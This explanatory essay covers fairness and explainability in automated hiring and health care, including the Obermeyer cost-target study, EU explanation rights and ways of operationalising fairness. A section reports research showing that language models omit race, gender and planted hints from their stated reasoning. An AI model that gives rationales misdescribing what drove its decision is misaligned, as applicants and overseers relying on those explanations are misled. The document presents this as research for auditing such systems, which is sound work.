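Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use either a GAM or SHAP to examine a model that predicted income from US census data. The researchers had built in six common problems. For instance, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the displays. Only four participants questioned the ages. Another said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

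The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real displays, and others saw scrambled versions that presented the least important features as the most important. The scrambled displays lowered people's confidence in the model, but not their ratings of whether it was ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as ready. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score in the display for a single prediction meant.

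More experienced participants were more sceptical, and people who used the GAM read its displays more accurately than people who used SHAP. The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, which may have made faults harder to find. But the 11 people in the first study could explore the data, and they also missed most of the faults. Researchers rarely watch practitioners at work like this. Deng and colleagues found only three examples among their 161 studies.

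### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be as complicated as the black box, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

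The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is weak for tabular data. In the census exercise by Kaur and colleagues, the GAM was 90.7% accurate and the black box 90.4%. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) also describes modern GAMs as competitive on such data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people never try to build a readable model.

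The objection is much stronger for images and free text, where *InstaSHAP* describes the gap between GAMs and black boxes as extremely large. It therefore applies to a tool that reads whole CVs. An employer could avoid the problem by asking applicants to fill in a form and scoring the answers with a GAM, but would lose any information that only the free text contains.

A readable model can still mislead its readers. Several GAMs may fit the same data about equally well but produce different curves, so a clear curve isn't necessarily the right one. The curves also take effort to read. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), a study of 57 people, found that the number of bends in a curve predicted the mental load of reading it. Kaur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which too much detail about a model led people to follow its mistakes.

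None of these replies is a reason to explain a black box afterwards, because those explanations also take effort to read, and they may misdescribe the model. Rudin's advice looks sound for a screening tool that works from a form.

### Language models' stated reasons

A language model can write its own explanation. Many models produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

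In hiring, a model's stated reasoning can leave out a factor that changed its decision. Karvonen and Marks found models favouring black or female candidates, but found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 CVs for which its decision changed when only the candidate's apparent race or gender did. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because some models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically black institutions, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory.

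*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs. The work history stayed the same, but names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording varied. All five models gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%, partly because of the stereotyped adjectives that the researchers had added. The written recommendations described the female versions as warmer, largely echoing those adjectives. A recruiter who reads one CV and one rationale cannot notice the salary gap, because it is visible only when versions are compared.

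*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses such comparisons to search for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. Its method tests whether particular attributes shift the model's decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions, then excludes any that appear in the model's reasoning. The search found some unmentioned influences in hiring.

Models differ in how often they omit an influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly downloadable models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an employer that keeps only the answers may lose most of the evidence. These rates are rough, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to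 12.9 percentage points apart.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. Asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned that the river was in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked the reverse, it argued that comparing places on different continents made no sense, and again answered no. Between 0.04% and about 13% of pairs were inconsistent in this way, depending on the model, and models trained to think at length generally did better. These rates are much lower than Young's partly because they cover all the questions, whereas Young counted only cases where a hint had already changed the answer.

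Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile, because a mention of race there indicates a problem. If race isn't mentioned, an employer still needs to test the model with matched CVs, and to repeat the test when the model changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured black applicants by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap.

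### Different readers, different needs

Developers, auditors, decision-makers and affected people want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that suits one of them may be useless to another.

| Reader | Question | Most useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model make this mistake? | Feature credits for many cases, checked by changing the inputs |
| Auditor | Does the model treat groups differently? | Results for matched cases and whole groups, using a method chosen in advance |
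| Decision-maker | Should I follow this score? | The main factors, what the tool doesn't know and how often it is wrong |
| Affected person | What counted against me, and can I challenge it? | The data used and what would have changed the result |

Decision-makers also need a reason to think before following an AI's recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A persuasive explanation could make people even more likely to follow biased recommendations.

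A chart showing that postcode contributed 0.20 is of little use to the applicant in the SHAP example. It would help her more to know that she would have scored 0.50 if the model had no information about her postcode, and that the pass mark is, say, 0.60.

### A legal right to an explanation

EU law gives people a right to something like this. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

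The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system is. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that she can give her view and contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

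The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law behind the judgment, gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If a language model rejected a CV because of race but wrote a rationale about experience, that rationale would not describe what the model "actually applied". An accurate explanation can still reveal a bad reason. An employer that truthfully says it rejected an applicant because of their postcode has explained its decision, but other rules determine whether it may use postcodes.

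Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from having to disclose more. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law can't block access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. An employer or software vendor can still argue for secrecy, subject to the same review.

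## Why can a fair model still produce unfair results?

A model can pass every fairness test its developer runs and still contribute to unfair treatment, because those tests usually cover only the model. The model may accurately predict the wrong thing, or people may apply its scores unevenly. Sometimes changing a policy would do more good than any model.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

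In an unusually well-documented case from American health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that picks out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care scheme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those who scored between the 55th and 97th.

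The researchers had information that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the next year.

The model predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked whether the same score meant the same spending in each group would have found little wrong.

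However, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. This was because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport or time off work, and the study also cites evidence of mistrust and discrimination. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

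To estimate the effect on access to the scheme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores. The last two columns show this group's share of all patients' costs and chronic conditions.

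| Outcome predicted | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the scheme partly to save money. The choice of target depends on the scheme's purpose, which can't be determined from the data.

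The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index combining health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That figure describes which patients the algorithm would rank highly, and the study did not test whether the change made patients healthier.

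### Why parity on the wrong target doesn't help

Any fairness metric that compares predictions with recorded outcomes is only useful if the records measure the right thing. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the health algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. But cost is a poor measure of need when access to care is unequal.

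A screening tool trained on managers' ratings could have the same problem. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of the 1,000 in group B would do the job well, but managers would recognise all 500 in A and only 300 of the 400 in B. A tool that predicted those ratings perfectly would pass 500 people from A and 300 from B.

The tool has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups when judged against the ratings. Judged against how well people would really do the job, its true positive rate is still 1 in A but only 0.75 in B, where it rejects 100 capable people. Software that equalises error rates would change nothing, because the rates measured against the ratings are already equal. The impact ratio of 0.6 doesn't depend on the ratings, so it would at least lead people to ask questions. But the vendor could truthfully reply that fewer people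 in B are qualified, and no one could tell from the ratings that a perfect tool would have a ratio of 0.8.

The employer needs a better record of performance, such as work samples that assessors score without knowing who produced them. Creating that record takes knowledge of the job more than skill with fairness software.

### The people around the model

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a tool within one cannot be fair by itself. Computer scientists learn to describe software by its inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. This habit, called abstraction, makes code easy to reuse, but when the goal is fairness it can lead developers into five mistakes, which the paper calls traps.

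Developers fall into the framing trap when they consider only part of the system that determines whether people are treated fairly. For example, some American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A developer might promise that certain score thresholds will keep racial disparities below a set limit. But judges make the decisions, and if they follow the scores only sometimes, or override them more often for one group, the disparities may exceed that limit.

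The same can happen in hiring. Suppose an employer adjusts its tool to pass 440 applicants from each group, for an impact ratio of 1.0. If managers then interview everyone on the list from group A but skip a quarter of those from group B, the ratio for interviews is 330 / 440 = 0.75. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text, also warns that components which seem fair in isolation don't necessarily make a fair system. For example, if a CV screen and a later video assessment each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for group B, both meet the four-fifths threshold, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which is below the required 0.8.

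Employers and hospitals often hope that human reviewers will catch a model's mistakes. In the health study, doctors could use patients' records when deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the scheme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulated race-blind lottery that kept the real enrolment rate at each level of risk. The lottery gave 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any, although the simulation could not include everything that affected their decisions.

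Experimental evidence supports this. In the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. Those who worked without AI, or with an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. If reviewers accept 90% of a tool's rejections and disagree roughly at random, they will reinstate only about 10 of the 100 capable applicants rejected in the example above.

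### New settings, fixed definitions and side effects

The portability trap is to assume that a tool designed for one setting will be fair in another. Much the same code can predict who will repay a loan, reoffend or succeed in a job, but the mistakes have different consequences. Selbst and colleagues point out that a CV screen's wrongful rejection ends someone's chances, while a wrongful pass means a little extra interviewing for the employer. In a pretrial tool, a false positive can keep someone in jail. A developer who moves a tool and its fairness metric between these settings may end up protecting people from the less harmful mistake. Moving a tool between two courts can also cause problems, because the courts may have different concerns.

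The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An employer that fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal. A metric that measures only outcomes can't distinguish the two cases, because the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule is similarly limited because it applies only to the first step of a disparate-impact claim. People also disagree about what counts as discrimination, and their views change over time. Developers who write one definition into code take a side in that dispute, often without anyone having debated the choice.

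The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the behaviour and priorities of the people around it. COMPAS, the criminal risk program, drew partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, which gave people a reason to understate the number. Job applicants have a similar reason to rewrite their CVs once they learn what scores well with a screening tool. Criminal sentences serve several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only the danger of reoffending, and judges may come to give that more weight because it has a number attached. A government could also adopt a tool to release more defendants, then use it to detain more of them after an election.

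### Should anyone build the system?

The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually takes more of its social setting into account never has to ask whether the model should exist. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, from solutionism to framing.

For pretrial detention, this means comparing a proposed risk score with judges' current decisions and with other policies before writing any code. If the aim is to jail fewer people before trial, a court could presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent offence, and would not need to score them. An employer could similarly compare a screening tool with its recruiters' past record and with a short work test for all applicants.

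The paper relies on examples and earlier social research, and doesn't measure how often each mistake occurs. Some of its checks are also hard to pass. One is whether a tool will affect its setting predictably, which nobody can know for certain in advance, though the paper suggests pilot studies. An employer that rejects a tool because of such doubts still has to choose among 2,000 applicants, and its recruiters may be more biased than the software. It is therefore essential to compare the tool with existing practice.

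### What toolkits ask people to do

Most of the 27 AI ethics toolkits that *Seeing Like a Toolkit* examined concentrate on technical tasks, although toolkits could also help teams think about these wider questions. Technology companies contributed to 16 of the 27, and 11 included open-source code. The most common intended users were developers, data scientists and designers, and only one toolkit listed community groups.

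Several kits describe fairness as both a social and a technical problem, and tell teams to consult the people their systems might harm. They rarely explain how to find those people or how to consult them. One kit recommends a "neutral" researcher to make sure everyone is heard, but does not define "neutral". An engineer working on the screening tool would get code for the impact ratio but little help finding rejected applicants to consult.

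Exceptions included the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives residents questions to put to officials and vendors, and Design Ethically, which has resources for workers who want to organise. The researchers chose the 27 toolkits for variety, so the counts don't represent all toolkits. Fairlearn has since added material on the five traps to its user guide, which suggests toolkit makers can respond to this criticism.

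In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) goes further and questions the toolkit format itself. The paper argues that most kits reduce ethics to a box-ticking exercise for engineers and separate it from politics, which limits what the kits can change. It looks for alternatives in kits that draw on feminist theory and critical design, a tradition that uses design to question how things are done. Hollanek would still use toolkits, including those from large companies, as long as their makers don't oversell them. The criticism of mainstream kits rests largely on earlier reviews, so it is better read as an interpretation of existing evidence than as new evidence. Discussion cards might well prompt the employer to ask whether to build a screening tool, which a metrics package won't do, but the employer would still need the metrics package to discover a ratio of 0.6.

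### The case for formal methods

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter may not know why she rejected someone, or may not admit it. The developer of a screening algorithm, however, has to choose training data and an outcome to predict. Investigators can examine those choices and rerun the algorithm on altered applications if the law makes the developer keep the records and hand them over.

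The health study, which shares an author with that paper, is good evidence for the argument. The researchers traced the bias to a single choice, and the manufacturer could test a remedy on millions of records, whereas nobody could rerun thousands of doctors' past decisions with a different goal. But the researchers had exceptional access. Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders usually have to infer how they work from their results, and an employer that buys a screening tool may have to do the same.

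Formal work can also help people who want social change, as Abebe, Barocas and colleagues argued in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). It can measure an injustice, make an institution state its goals precisely, or prove that a promised technical fix is impossible. For example, because fairness metrics conflict, a rejected applicant has grounds to doubt a vendor's claim that its tool is fair by every measure.

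Some formal methods test directly for the wrong-target problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested one, called AEquity, on health insurance data. Using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, AEquity could help identify which of three outcomes produced the least bias: total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions. Because the check needs so few records, a team can run it before building the full model, but it can only compare outcomes that someone has thought to record.

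Another option is to use a causal model, which sets out which facts influence which others, so that a researcher can ask what would have happened if one fact had been different. Kusner and Loftus (2020) use the example of a work visa in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, which Stoyanovich and Wood include in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Country of origin affects both an applicant's religion and the visa decision, and religion may affect the decision too. With the model, a researcher can ask whether the same person would have received a visa if she had been Christian. The data alone usually can't show which causal model is right, so the researcher also needs experiments and knowledge of the setting.

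Kusner and Loftus support formal methods, but they agree with critics that some problems are unsuitable for algorithms. One warning sign is that a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the causal model. Another is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

### Green's broader idea of fairness

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green proposes substantive algorithmic fairness, an approach that keeps formal methods but makes their use depend on a wider analysis. The analysis starts from the inequalities behind a decision instead of the decision alone, and covers two kinds of harm. Relational harms come from unequal relations between groups, and structural harms come from institutions that turn those inequalities into further disadvantage. The question of whether an algorithm would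 help comes only after this analysis. Green applies the approach to pretrial reform and does not try to turn it into another formula.

For the screening tool, the analysis would begin with why 50% of group A is qualified but only 30% of group B. If the job advertisement reached the groups through different channels, the employer can change where it advertises, which could raise the impact ratio without changing the software. The employer could also ask why one CV screen has so much power over people's prospects. It might drop a requirement that doesn't predict performance, or train promising applicants who narrowly miss the standard. An algorithm could help by showing which requirements exclude the most people in group B.

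These are usable suggestions, and a fairness metric would not have produced them. They are most useful before the employer buys a tool or decides what it should do, and much less useful to a recruiter who has 2,000 applications and must set a pass mark this week. She can't repair unequal schooling, and the analysis doesn't establish how much of it her employer should make up for. She also still has to choose which fairness metric to prioritise, because the analysis doesn't remove the mathematical conflict between them. Green's approach gets around the impossibility result only to the extent that the employer can narrow the gap between the groups or make less depend on the score.

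## What does it take to turn a principle into a requirement?

An employer can promise to hire fairly without changing how it hires. Researchers use the term "operationalising" for turning such a promise into a task that someone else can check. To do this, somebody has to decide what fairness means for the job, how to measure it, how large a gap between groups is too large, and who must act on the result. Most published principles leave those decisions open.

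### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

The agreement was weaker than those counts suggest. Some documents discussed fairness in terms of preventing bias, and others in terms of diversity, a right to appeal, or access to the benefits of AI. Companies referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Jobin and colleagues also found no clear answer on which principle should take priority when two conflict, or on who should enforce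 them.

Four employers could therefore sign the same statement about fair hiring and act on it in four different ways. One might equalise selection rates, another might equalise the chances of qualified applicants, a third might let rejected applicants appeal, and the last might just advertise more widely.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and grouped their contents under 17 principles. While 96% of the documents set out norms, only 2% included practical tools for applying them. Almost all were guidelines with no legal force, and even among government documents fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. The review also repeats an example of two documents that differ widely on the same principle, privacy. A Chinese white paper from 2018 accepts that AI may gather more information about people than they agreed to share,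 whereas an Indian discussion paper calls for people to know enough to give meaningful consent.

Neither review covers the whole world. Jobin and colleagues' review has no document from an individual African or South American country, and Corrêa's team could read only five languages. Nearly two-thirds of the 200 documents in Corrêa's review date from 2017 to 2019, so the figures describe the period before most of the binding rules.

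### The comparison with medicine

Many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy and be just. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI development lacks four things that helped these principles succeed in medicine.

Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. By contrast, the developer of a tool that screens job applicants works for a vendor, the vendor works for the employer, and none of them has the applicant as a client.

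Medicine also has a long history of shared norms, which the profession has revised after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. The profession has well-tested ways of putting principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and precedents. Doctors who violate its norms can lose their licence to practise, whereas in most countries a software engineer can carry on working after her professional body expels her.

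Hospitals and drug companies also have to watch their budgets, but Mittelstadt argues that they do so under strict rules that protect patients. The gap in accountability between medicine and AI is smaller than it was in 2019, because the EU has adopted its AI Act and New York City enforces Local Law 144. But still nobody has the kind of duty to a rejected applicant that a doctor has to a patient.

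Mittelstadt's most useful point is that agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule based on it. Nearly everyone may agree that hiring should be fair, but someone who thinks equal error rates matter more can still reject a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to give reasons for the rule itself.

### Are principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless because companies can define contested words to suit decisions they have already made, isolated because the technology industry and computer science courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. For instance, Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to veto a project. Munn adds that the money and expertise spent on writing principles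 could have been put to better use. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, is also sceptical, and points out that the law doesn't require anyone to be ethical.

Defenders of principles argue that some vagueness is useful because fairness metrics conflict and the best choice depends on the setting. A general principle can state the value, and a more detailed guideline can require the developer to choose a metric and publish the choice. Such guidelines exist, including one with more than 70 requirements. They also argue that a principle can become a requirement without a technical formula, as long as someone can tell whether the developer has met it, and that enforcement can come from laws or certification schemes that build on the guidelines.

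Another defence is that principles shape a profession's culture. Medicine moved from "doctor knows best" towards respect for patients' choices, and this changed how doctors follow the rule on informed consent. A doctor who believes in the principle makes sure the patient understands the treatment instead of only collecting a signature. Similarly, a recruiter who cares about fairness might look into an odd result that no rule covers.

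The defenders are right that detailed guidelines exist, which refutes the claim that nobody can operationalise a principle, but the 2% figure from Corrêa and colleagues suggests that they are rare. Some of their requirements are also still vague, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a developer has explained a system's limits "clearly". The argument from culture is plausible, but it relies on the analogy with medicine that Mittelstadt disputes. Whether codes change what developers do is a question for experiments.

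Munn is also closer to the defenders than the title suggests. The paper's alternatives include audits, dataset documentation and clear lines of accountability, all ways of putting principles into practice.

### A written requirement for the screening tool

The table shows how an employer might turn "hiring should be fair" into a requirement for the applicant-screening tool. The details are invented.

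| Step | What the employer writes down |
|---|---|
| Choose a meaning | People who could do the job well should have the same chance of an interview in both groups |
| Name those affected | Applicants in groups A and B, including older applicants and people with gaps in their CVs |
| Choose a measurement | The share of capable applicants the tool passes, judged by work samples that assessors mark without names; the impact ratio as an early warning |
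| Set a threshold and sample size | Investigate if the impact ratio over 12 months is below 0.8 or the gap is statistically significant, with at least 390 applicants per group |
| Assign an owner | The HR director, who can suspend the tool without asking anyone |
| Record evidence | The tool's version, the counts, the calculation, the decision and the reasons for it |
| Monitor | Check every quarter, and after any change to the tool or to job advertising |
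| Provide redress | On request, a recruiter who hasn't seen the score reviews a rejected application within ten days, before anyone fills the job |

The first step is to state what the principle means in ordinary words, because a formula can hide the meaning. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes fairness as an essentially contested construct. A construct is something, such as socioeconomic status or teaching ability, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from other facts. It is essentially contested if people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe had different ideas of fairness in their dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk program, even though the dispute looked mathematical, and arguing in formulas made it harder for defendants to see what was at stake or take part. Because the first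 row of the table is in ordinary words, an applicant can read it and object to it.

She might object that it treats fairness as a matter of groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar treatment, but someone still has to decide which applicants are similar. Suppose two people have the same grades, but one of them worked night shifts while studying. Whether they are equally good candidates depends on what the employer values.

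Naming the people affected can change what the employer measures. Someone who missed two years of work through illness could belong to either of the groups being compared, so a tool that rejected everyone with a gap in their CV might still have an impact ratio of 1.0. Munn recommends consulting the groups most harmed by AI systems. Former applicants could tell the employer about such problems before it decides what to test.

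### Does the measurement measure the right thing?

The employer can't directly observe who "could do the job well", so it needs a stand-in, such as managers' ratings. The previous section described how these ratings could hide 100 capable people in group B. Jacobs and Wallach offer checks from the social sciences that could catch such a problem before the employer relies on the ratings.

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree when the thing measured hasn't changed. A model that used pupils' test results gave one New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

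A simple reliability check could also have exposed a fault in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system added up each claimant's wages over a one-month window. If two monthly pay packets fell inside the same window, it treated them as one month's income and cut the claimant's benefit. Rerunning the calculation with a different start date would have revealed the problem.

Validity is whether a measurement captures what it should. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The last column of the table applies them to managers' ratings.

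| Aspect of validity | Question | Possible warning sign in managers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | The person everyone turns to for help has a low rating |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Ratings reward long hours and ignore the quality of the work |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Ratings and blind-marked work samples rank people differently |
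| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something unrelated? | Ratings are higher for people who share the manager's hobbies |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of it? | Customers complain just as often about highly rated staff |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded expectations? | Ratings don't rise after training that improves the work |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Staff put more effort into pleasing managers than into the job |

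Agreement between measures is reassuring only if at least one of them is sound. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending if the police arrest them again, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that never lead to an arrest. Another risk tool based on arrests would probably give similar scores because it would share these errors. Likewise, an employer learns little from agreement between two vendors' tools if both vendors trained them on managers' ratings.

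Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that these checks take time. Their examples come from cases where the harm was already known, and they did not test whether teams that use the checks build fairer systems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that developers still give this kind of validity limited attention when they evaluate AI.

### Why a threshold needs a sample size

Suppose the employer requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, so the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool complies. It would also comply if it passed 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, even though those results would be much stronger evidence that the tool favours group A.

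A standard test compares the gap between the two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (a − b) / √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) ]

Here a and b are the selection rates, n and m are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined. With 100 applicants in each group, p is 0.45 and the denominator is √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02), or about 0.070. The gap is 0.10, so z is about 1.4. With 1,000 in each group, the denominator is about 0.022 and z is about 4.5. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When there is no real difference, chance produces a gap that large about one time in twenty.

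| Applicants per group | Selected from A and B | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the underlying ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 and 40 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 500 and 400 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 0.73 to 0.88 |

If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 16% of samples of 100 per group, but in fewer than one in 100,000 samples of 1,000 per group. The last column shows that the larger sample practically rules out equal treatment but doesn't establish whether the tool's underlying ratio is above or below 0.8.

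A threshold therefore needs a sample size, and the employer also has to set the period it covers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply every month, and the tool always passes 50 from one group and 40 from the other. No single month gives a significant result, but the combined data for a year do (z = 4.9). An employer that looked only at monthly figures could miss the gap all year. Testing too many gaps creates the opposite problem. A team that checks 20 separate gaps should expect about one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone alike.

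The 390 in the employer's requirement comes from the same statistics. If the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a sample of about 390 per group has an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. With 100 per group, the chance is only about 30%.

The better measurement takes even more effort. Suppose 200 randomly chosen applicants from each group take the work-sample test, and 100 in A and 80 in B prove capable. If the tool had passed 80 of the capable applicants in A and 56 of those in B, the true positive rates would be 0.8 and 0.7. The gap is ten percentage points, but z is only about 1.6. The employer therefore uses the impact ratio as an early warning, although it doesn't measure who is capable.

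A small firm may never have 390 applicants from each group. It can ask the vendor for results pooled across customers, though those customers' applicants may differ from its own. It can also run the tool on as many pairs of CVs as it likes, where the CVs in each pair differ only in the signs of group membership.

### Who acts on the result?

The requirement's owner has to be able to stop the tool. If the owner can only write a memo, the requirement has the same weakness as Google's council. The head of recruitment is a natural choice, but she may be under pressure to fill posts quickly, and suspending the tool would leave her with 2,000 CVs to read. Mittelstadt warns that people who put the public's interests before their company's often face serious personal consequences. An owner will find it easier to suspend the tool if the job description includes the power to do so.

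The employer also depends on its vendor. Many people influence how an AI system behaves, and Mittelstadt notes that a fault can rarely be traced to a single person. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce updates and supply the data needed for the tests. Otherwise the HR director may be responsible for a tool that changed without her knowledge.

The written record lets someone else repeat the calculation. Munn recommends two kinds of document that would help: datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which report how a model performs under different conditions and for different groups. The employer should add its reasons for keeping or suspending the tool, since neither document would contain them.

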